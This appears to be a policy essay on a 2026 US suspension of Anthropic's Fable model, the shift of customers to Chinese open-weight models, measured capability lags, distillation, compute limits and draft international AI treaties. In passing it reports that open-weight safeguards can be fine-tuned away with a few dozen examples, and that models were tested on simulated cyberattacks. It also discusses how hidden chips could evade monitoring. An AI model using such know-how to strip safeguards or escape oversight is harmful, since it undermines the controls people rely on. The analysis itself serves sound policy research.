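DeepSeek was already growing before the order. NPR reports that DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 9% in January to nearly 20% by mid-July. The company released its V4 model in April, and the cheap Flash version was OpenRouter's most-used model by mid-June.

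### The case that the order drove users away

People with quite different interests support the claim that US restrictions help Chinese developers. *US firms' growing adoption highlights rising competitiveness of Chinese AI models*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, cites analysts who believe that closer scrutiny of American models encourages overseas companies to try Chinese ones, though even this article puts cost first. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, sees a contradiction in the government acting as gatekeeper for American models while American companies turn to Chinese ones.

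Neither article compares users who lost access with users who didn't, and the timing makes a large direct effect unlikely. But the suspension could have had an indirect effect by changing what customers expect. Anthropic lost the right to serve a model within hours, and the government's letter did not explain the reason in detail. A foreign company building a product on an American model now has to allow for that possibility. It might keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup, because no government can withdraw a copy the company already has.

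A company that set up an open-weight model as a backup would resemble the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC, which began removing American technology from its supply chain before any major control applied to it. The backup would produce very little traffic until the company needed it, so it would not show up in current usage figures. We would also not expect the company to delete it when Washington restored Fable. The continued rise after 1 July is therefore evidence against customers having switched only while Fable was unavailable, but much weaker evidence about lasting distrust.

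A clearer sign would be a company paying more, or accepting a worse model, to avoid American suppliers. But in the best-documented switches, the customers saved money. Some large companies seem more worried about Chinese suppliers than American ones. Airbnb told CNBC that it mainly uses American models and runs the few Chinese ones it uses only through US-based providers.

### Comparing countries

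If losing American services pushes people towards Chinese models, people should use those models more in countries where American services are unavailable. Austin Horng-En Wang and Kyle Siler-Evans of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, counted monthly visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services from April 2024 to May 2025 (Conversable Economist, 2026).

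That period includes the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, so the data can help show how people respond when a strong, inexpensive competitor appears. But the data end more than a year before the Fable order. Counts of website visits also exclude people who download a model. They exclude most of OpenRouter's traffic too, because developers' programs send requests to a model without opening a chatbot's website.

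Countries without American services differ in other ways. Some are under sanctions or censor foreign websites, and many people there may be unable to pay for a subscription. High use of a free Chinese chatbot there could be due to price, politics or the lack of alternatives. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare usage in the same countries before and after American companies withdrew.

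Even that method would not work well for June 2026, because Anthropic disabled its models everywhere and no country kept normal access to serve as a comparison. It would be more useful to compare customers, for example by checking whether companies that had relied on Anthropic moved to Chinese models faster than similar companies that had relied on OpenAI. This would be closer to the comparison Liu and colleagues made for the 2007 US export rule.

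The country figures make it unlikely that customers in China account for most of the growth. An earlier report on the use of AI models, summarised in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, ranked China fourth by share of tokens, behind the United States, Singapore and Germany. Only about 5% of requests were in Chinese. Singapore's high rank is a reason for caution, because it is a small country with many regional headquarters, which may be sending requests for users elsewhere.

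### What governments could do about it

The US government got promises of earlier involvement in return for lifting the order. Anthropic said it would give designated agencies access to major new models before release, share information about ways around its safeguards and set up teams to work on government priorities. It also promised government testers a "significant" amount of computing power, without giving a figure. The company had worked with US agencies on testing for nearly two years, so some of these commitments expand existing work.

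Other governments had no say in the order or in lifting it, even though all their citizens outside the United States lost access. A national AI model is an obvious way to depend less on such decisions, but most countries lack the hardware to train a competitive one. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which cloud companies serve customers. Only 30 of those countries offered the kind of chips used for AI. The United States and China together had 49 regions with such chips, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world.

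The Gulf states have gone further than most, but not because of the Fable order, which came seven months after the United States approved advanced chip purchases by G42 and Humain. That approval set only a maximum, so we cannot infer from it how many chips the two companies bought or how much computing power they put into their own models.

Adapting an open-weight model costs a government far less than training one from scratch, though officials may describe either as building a national model. Gomes notes that developers now publish small versions that run on ordinary servers, as Alibaba did with its Qwen3.5 family in February 2026. Adapting a Chinese model spreads Chinese AI further, but it also gives the government a copy that neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off. The government would still depend on China for a better version next year, unless it moved to another developer's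 model.

### Does restriction move use out of sight?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is more concerned with whether anyone can supervise people's use of AI than with whose models they use. He argues that when governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to unofficial tools, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western rules. Authorities then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk may not fall by much.

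Gomes contrasts this with restriction that comes with an alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. Most users would probably accept monitoring in exchange for a good, cheap service, but those who still went elsewhere would include the people most determined to avoid supervision. Gomes prefers to leave models open and build checks into the chips that run them, though he admits that older chips without such checks would remain in use for years.

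If users switch to open-weight models, authorities could lose controls like those on Fable. Anthropic screens requests for dangerous content, and it can close accounts. It also requires customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around its safeguards. None of this applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. They can also remove the model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples. Gomes cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough.

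His evidence that restriction itself causes people to move to unmonitored tools is weaker. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that employers struggle to enforce bans. But a public tool can be a mainstream chatbot such as ChatGPT, whose developer can still monitor requests. The survey also gives no figure for what employees would have used without the ban.

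He also points to chip smuggling, including the $160 million Gatekeeper case. Smuggled chips put computing power beyond the reach of US authorities, but the smugglers were evading a hardware control. Their actions do not show that people who lose access to an online model will start running one at home, which takes different skills and much more effort than choosing another website. Hugging Face had more than two million public models in 2025. They are easy to find, but many are variations on the same few originals, and their number would probably have grown without any restriction.

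Some of the users who switched to Chinese models in 2026 can still be monitored. NPR reports that many reach the models through companies such as Featherless and OpenRouter, so that their data stay in the United States. American authorities can regulate those companies or ask a court for their records. But the monitoring then falls to the hosting company instead of the developer. A company that hosts 30,000 models is unlikely to know each one's dangers as well as the developer that trained it, and it may have less reason to look for misuse.

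Gomes's argument also mainly concerns restrictions on open-weight models, whereas the June order withheld only closed ones. If governments restricted both, a business like Lindy would find it harder to switch openly, because American hosts would have to remove the Chinese models. Some users would give up or return to an American developer. Others would download a copy from abroad. His prediction is most plausible for this last group, because they would have a reason to hide what they were doing.

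Gomes accepts that limits can reduce real risks, particularly from models with extreme capabilities. For Mythos, the number of people who switch matters much less than who they are. An email company that moves to DeepSeek adds many tokens to the Chinese total but creates very little danger. A skilled criminal group running its own model might use too few tokens to affect any of these charts, and if it avoids the routers and hosting services, its usage won't appear in their data.

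## How soon could developers outside a frontier AI limit reach it?

A criminal group that can't get Mythos could wait for another developer to publish the weights of an equally good model. By most estimates, the best open-weight models of 2026 matched closed models that were two to eight months older. Those estimates measure the gap while American companies keep advancing. If an agreement stopped those companies from advancing, developers outside it would have a fixed target but would also lose some of the help they now get from the leaders.

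### Measuring the lag

Evaluators usually measure the capability lag by running a new model through a set of tests, then counting back to the release of the first frontier model that did as well. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index.

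Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier are rough, and a difference of a month or two between them may mean nothing. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. But Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range that includes the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6.

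*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models only on cybersecurity. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Together, the two tests show a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns that this result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the much larger jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

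The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar lag on cyber tasks but a longer one overall. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model on par with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI checked this with an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%. On a public set of competition maths problems, all three scored at least 97%. Public tests can make trailing developers look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can train for them and because strong models all score near the top.

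Newer estimates mostly fall in the same range. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's collection of its findings, includes an October 2026 estimate for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks and a September estimate for reasoning about photos of half-built furniture. Sebastian Raschka, a language-model engineer, scores every model on one fixed version of an index because the tests in the usual version change often. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports his results up to December 2026.

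| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models, general | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models, general | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models, furniture assembly | About 7 months |
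| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| HeadTopics | December 2026 | Open-weight models since 2024, general | 2 to 6 months |

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro.

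Some reports describe the gap in points instead of months. In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on the LiveBench test, on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. The following month, on a different index, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and K3.1 Pro 47, a gap of 28%. These percentages don't measure how long the follower needs to catch up, because two points near the top of a test can take longer to gain than ten in the middle.

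### What happens when the frontier stops

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a newsletter article, distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, and every lag in the table is of this kind. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. It is a forecast, and it is the number that matters for an agreement.

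The two are equal only if the follower keeps moving at the same speed after the leaders stop. It might not, because some of its progress comes from them. A simple illustration shows how much this could matter. Suppose a follower has kept a steady lag of L months, so that each month it gains as much as the frontier does. The frontier then stops, and a share s of the follower's progress stops with it. The follower now gains only (1 − s) of its usual amount each month, so:

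catch-up time = L / (1 − s)

The values of s below are invented.

| Share of progress that stops (s) | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 0.8 | 20 months | 35 months |

The choice of s changes the answer far more than the disagreement between Epoch AI and AISI does. The value of s could even be negative, because followers would speed up if American engineers moved abroad to keep working, as German submarine designers did in the 1920s, or if chips that American companies no longer needed became cheap to rent. With s at −0.25, a four-month lag would close in a little over three months.

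Treating s as constant is also a simplification. Followers would probably start with many frontier answers and methods they had not yet used, then slow down as they used them up.

### How much followers learn from the leaders

Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews how much this helps companies that have far less computing power than the leaders. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. Ordinary training would have needed several times as much computing power to reach the same score on a test of science questions, and more than a hundred times as much on a maths test.

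Distillation seems to save less across a wide range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a company needs by several times overall, and doubts that the saving reaches tenfold.

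Distillation doesn't take much data. A developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, while the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. But a small model can't learn everything this way. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a set of competition maths problems after distillation, close to R1's 80%, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 29%. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task still needs to let its model learn by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing power.

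US officials tend to give distillation a larger role. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. The Decoder, a news site, suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3 did badly on some cyber tests. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 failed in all 41 attempts to run code of its choice through a browser flaw, whereas the best models succeeded 20 times on average. American developers block many dangerous cyber requests, so a developer distilling their models might have had less to copy. But Moonshot, K3's developer, may also have spent less effort on such tasks or lacked the computing power, so the results are weak evidence about K3's other abilities.

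Followers also copy methods. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Even a follower that instantly understood a new method would still have to train a model, which Epoch AI estimates would take perhaps three months.

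This evidence suggests that s depends on what a limit does to existing models, but it doesn't give a value for s, because a saving in computing power isn't a share of monthly progress. If American companies stopped training but kept selling access to Fable, followers could go on distilling it until they had nearly caught up, and the methods behind it would stay as well known as before. In that case s might be small. If the companies also withdrew their strongest models, as Anthropic did in June 2026, followers would lose the best models to distil from, and s could be much higher. It would probably be higher still once a follower had caught up and wanted to go further, because distillation is mainly a way of catching up.

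Events in late 2026 may provide a test. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and the US restricted chip rental in November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. It also reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell how much each measure contributed.

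### Why a fixed computing limit weakens

Most proposals would limit training compute instead of progress itself, so developers would still find ways to train better models with the same number of calculations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that such a limit would not pause AI development even if set below what developers commonly use.

Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. The time until a developer needs only a tenth as much is:

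years = log 10 / log r

| Yearly improvement in efficiency (r) | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years |
| Tenfold | 1 year |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that much compute. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could train an equally good model under the limit after about 15 months, or after about nine months if it improves sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues expect this, so they would also restrict research on more efficient methods.

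Even without a limit, a developer has already surpassed an older frontier model using less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and gives the model an index score of 126. DeepSeek-V3.2 took a fifth of that in December 2025 and scored 146.5. A 2023 ban on training with more than half of GPT-4's computing power would not have covered DeepSeek-V3.2, though DeepSeek might have struggled to build it without larger American models to learn from. DeepSeek also improved its models with almost constant computing power. Its May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.2, about four points less than V3.2, with nearly the same estimated training compute.

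Such comparisons are much harder to turn into a yearly rate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5, from August 2025, with roughly an eleventh of the estimated computing power. The implied elevenfold improvement in less than six months is uncertain because Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, OpenAI may not have been trying to save computing power, and Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models. The result also depends on the task, as the distillation results for maths and science show. Some methods save more computing power in larger training runs than in smaller ones, so gains at the frontier may not carry over to a developer working under a limit.

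The limit might also change the rate. Companies spend most of their research computing power on experiments, and a strict limit could make it harder for them to check whether a new method works at scale. But a company that can't train a larger model has a strong reason to put its best people to work on efficiency, much as DeepSeek did with its slower chips.

Members of an agreement would also become more efficient, so their best permitted models would keep improving. An outsider would still have to catch up with improving models, but those models would improve more slowly than they would without the limit, and the outsider's own computing power would not be capped.

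### If only American developers stop

China would be the nearest follower if the limit covered only American companies. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Scher and colleagues think a US-only pause might gain about six months. They come close to assuming that s is zero, since they treat the lag as the time China would need to reach the limit.

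China's shortage of computing power could make the wait longer. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Ho doubts that a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can fully keep up with them, but catching up is easier if the leaders have stopped advancing. Suppose a Chinese developer had a tenth of the computing power behind the best American model, no extra chips and no help from American models. If its own methods improved threefold to sixfold a year, it would match that model in 1.3 to 2.1 years. The wait would probably be shorter in practice, because Chinese developers would keep buying and making chips and have already learned much of what they could from American models.

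By stopping, American companies would give up their lead to a rival with no matching limit, which restricts how long they would be willing to stop. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. If there is no such number, better measurements of the lag won't settle the argument over slowing down.

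A US-only limit would also leave the main suppliers of open-weight models free to continue. If a Chinese developer reached the limit, it could publish the weights, and everyone else would have access to a model at that level the same day.

### If China stops too

Chinese developers make the leading open-weight models, and China is the only country that regularly comes within a year of the American frontier. If an agreement also bound China, Scher and colleagues expect that the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up. They treat this as a rough guess and add that nobody knows how far today's frontier is from the much stronger systems they want to prevent.

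Evaluators have paid less attention to the countries that would remain. CAISI's trend charts compare only American and Chinese models, and none of the lags above covers Mistral, the French developer, or developers in the Gulf, South Korea or India. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top open-weight model in Raschka's index on 3 December, with 337, so any open-weight models he tested from those places scored lower. That puts them more than three months behind, and possibly much more. CAISI and AISI both judged GLM-5.2 the strongest open-weight model in June, at least on cyber tasks, which suggests that Mistral and the others were further behind than the six months CAISI measured for GLM.

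Computing power is easier to compare, though only between countries. According to 2025 figures cited by Gomes, all countries other than the United States and China together have only about 10% of the total performance of large AI chip clusters, and foreign companies control some of that. A developer in India or South Korea that wanted to train at the frontier would have to gather an unusually large share of that 10% in one place, or buy new chips whose sale the US government could block.

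The Gulf states are the clearest exception, since the US government has approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for G42 and Humain. A rough calculation shows what one such order could do. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assume that the approved chips are no faster than that, although they are, and that they run at a third of their top speed during training:

35,000 × 10¹⁵ × 1/3 = about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second

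Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips could perform that much computation in about nine weeks, so a Gulf company with its full allowance would have enough computing power to repeat the main training of a leading model from 2025. It would also need engineers and data, which it may not have, and spare chips for experiments. It would still have much less computing power than the leading companies use now.

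Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, so it has people who know how a leading developer works, but it has much less computing power. It also might not be free to use that knowledge, because Finke assumes that China and all NATO members, including France, sign the agreement. The Gulf states, South Korea and India are not in NATO, so under that version of an agreement they would be the main places to look for developers approaching the limit.

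No group of signatories could take back weights that developers had already published. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and anyone with a copy can keep using it for such attacks. A company in Seoul or Abu Dhabi could also build on K3.1 Pro instead of its own weaker models. On the day an agreement took effect, the models the company could run would be about three months behind the American frontier, but its ability to train better ones would be much further behind. The couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect can only refer to the gap in training ability.

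Good models also become easier to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If small models kept catching up with those already in circulation, an agreement would have little effect on who could use 2026-level abilities, even if it kept 2028-level abilities out of reach.

### Four months' notice

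If an outsider started to catch up, the members of an agreement might want to leave it. Finke recommends that a member give four months' notice before withdrawing. The recommendation is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, once far behind, has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Finke argues that members should be free to resume development before that country overtakes them.

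Finke assumes that the limit equals roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. In Epoch AI's data, the fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre is expected to take 12 months to build, while the fastest completed frontier facility took about four months. Finke uses the shorter time. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, 28% had a notice period that long or shorter.

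Four months is a cautious estimate of building time because it is a record, and a country building its first large data centre would probably take longer. The outsider would then have to train its model, perhaps for another three months. If a member gave notice on the day the outsider began construction, it could start its own training run at the same time as the outsider, probably with more chips and better engineers.

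But if the member learned about the building two months late, the outsider would have a two-month head start. Finke assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power, which makes late discovery quite likely. Monitoring the world's large chip purchases would help more than changing the notice period by a few weeks.

The calculation also assumes that the outsider needs a new building, which it wouldn't under a limit as low as the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. The 750 H100s that a Chinese company can still rent without triggering the November 2026 licensing rule could reach that total in about seven weeks, running at a third of their top speed. Many existing data centres are larger than that. Rising efficiency would have a similar effect under a higher limit, because after a year or two the outsider could match the members' old models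 with a fraction of the chips. Finke acknowledges that building times could fall if the restricted scale became easier to build. A notice period based on building times would need regular revision, as the computer thresholds of the 1990s did.

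## What could an agreement on frontier AI do about countries outside it?

A notice period would let the members of an agreement react once an outsider began to catch up. They could also try to stop it from catching up, by controlling its access to chips, restricting trade with it or giving it a reason to join. All of this is still hypothetical. The United States and China have started talking about AI risks, but as of early December 2026 they were not known to have agreed to any limit on how capable a model either may build.

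### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". The White House did not say when the channel would start or which incidents would justify using it, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

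Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the channel might cover an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Chen Jing, a Chinese researcher, told Global Times that a warning could describe an incident and the response to it without giving away a model's weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

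Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account calls for AI to stay under human control but names no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding.

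These arrangements give developers no reason to move, because they don't restrict development. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulations that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

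British Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to seek a wider agreement in 2027, a G20 compact on AI based on principles such as human control and independent verification, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This too is only a proposal, and Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that it does not aim to stop AI development.

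### A draft treaty

We have only proposals to show what a real limit might involve. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 is one of the most demanding. MIRI's researchers fear that AI much smarter than humans would lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its main decisions. The rules depend on how much computing power a developer uses.

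| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and only listed methods may be used |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

Members would have 120 days to put every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s combined into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. The draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

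Countries that stayed out would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, because members would refuse these sales by default. If one of these countries still tried to build superintelligence, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use other means to disrupt the work.

The Washington naval treaty stopped members' shipyards from building oversized ships for outsiders, but left ship designers free to work abroad. The MIRI draft is meant to control knowledge as well as hardware, unlike any restraint on warships or drones. It would still be hard to apply to a researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that governments aren't ready to sign anything like it, and suggest introducing it in stages.

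### Controlling chips and computing services

A country outside the agreement can't train a frontier model without thousands of AI chips, and very few companies can supply them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory they need. If China joined the agreement, Huawei would also have to refuse to sell to countries outside it. Those countries would then have no obvious alternative supplier, whereas a government that couldn't get an American drone could buy one from China or Turkey. A joint policy would work more like the nuclear suppliers' agreement than like today's mostly unilateral chip controls.

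An agreement would do less about chips that outsiders already have. The United States has approved large sales to the Gulf, for example, so members would need to persuade owners there to accept inspections. Taiwan is another difficulty, because most AI chips come from there and China would object to treating it as a separate country. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

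Someone could also hide chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. If 1,000 hidden H100s ran at a third of their top speed, they would reach the treaty's limit quickly:

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 1/3) = 3 million seconds, or about five weeks

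But if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, the same chips would take about six years to repeat that training, or about two years if they ran as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume. A small hidden data centre could therefore break the rule and still fall well short of the strongest models of 2025, unless its owner had better methods or more sites.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one large training run. They therefore propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but most of the other tools in their study need years of development. One of the simpler ideas is to limit the connections between groups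 of chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group, so they could answer users' questions but not take part in a large training run.

Under the MIRI draft, people in non-member countries could still rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would monitor all use of the chips. The American rule of November 2026 instead aims to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power. Monitored rental would give outsiders a legal alternative to smuggling, which is close to what Gomes recommends. Members could withdraw it to put more pressure on a country to join.

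### Trade limits and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how countries can use trade to bring outsiders into a treaty. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. If some countries had kept making them, production could have moved there.

To prevent this, members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. They also agreed to ban imports of some products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out would lose export markets, and would lose its supply of CFCs unless it made its own. But a non-member could keep trading if it showed it was obeying the same limits.

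China and India still held out at first. Both expected many more of their people to buy refrigerators, and they wanted help with the cost of switching to other chemicals. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund for developing countries, which already had an extra ten years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The timing suggests the money mattered, but it doesn't show how much the trade limits contributed, because chemical companies were bringing out substitutes in the same years.

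The treaty also created a black market. Rich countries ended nearly all their CFC production by 1996, while developing countries could legally continue until 2010. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States and Europe for people refilling old refrigerators and car air conditioners. The smugglers often labelled the gas as recycled, which was still legal to sell. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again. In both cases the illegal supply was a small fraction of the production that the treaty had ended.

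AI chips resemble CFCs in that they are physical goods from a few producers and outsiders need a continuing supply, since chips become outdated within years. A trained model is very different, because anyone with one copy of its weights can make as many more as they like, while a CFC smuggler has to bring in more gas for every refill. Scientists discovered the later cheating on CFCs by measuring the gases in the air around the world, but they have no comparable way to detect AI training.

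A ban on products made with a forbidden model would be hard to enforce, because customs officers can't reliably tell which model helped write a piece of software the way they can test the gas in a refrigerator. It would be easier to restrict the companies that host models. In October 2026, Amazon began offering Zhipu's GLM-5.3 through its cloud service and sharing the revenue with Zhipu, according to Global Times. An agreement could forbid such deals for models that broke its limits. The developer would lose paying customers in member countries, though people there could still download the weights if the developer published them.

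The Montreal fund also had an easier job than an AI fund would. Refrigerator buyers hardly cared which gas kept their food cold. Members of an AI agreement could not offer an equally capable substitute for a forbidden model, because they would be trying to prevent that very capability. They could instead pay for countries outside the agreement to use models that already exist. That would satisfy many businesses, judging by how many chose cheaper Chinese models in 2026, but not a government that wanted the strongest possible cyberweapon.

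### Rewards for joining

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civilian nuclear energy to countries that agree not to have nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement could similarly offer computing power to its members. Under the MIRI draft, members could normally buy AI chips and use them to run existing models. Countries with few chips of their own would gain the most.

Scher and colleagues are more cautious about chipmaking machines, which can keep producing chips for many years, because a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. The United States and China would therefore both have to approve each sale of these machines. They could also limit how many AI chips the world produced.

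Access to a model over the internet would be a less reliable reward than chips, since the provider can cut it off. Foreign users lost access to Fable within hours in June 2026, so other governments would probably want a guarantee against a similar cutoff. Chips might not give them full control either, because the MIRI draft allows for devices that would let the United States and China disable a member's chips remotely if inspectors couldn't verify their use. Such devices would make it harder for a country to take the chips and then leave the agreement, but they would also make joining less attractive.

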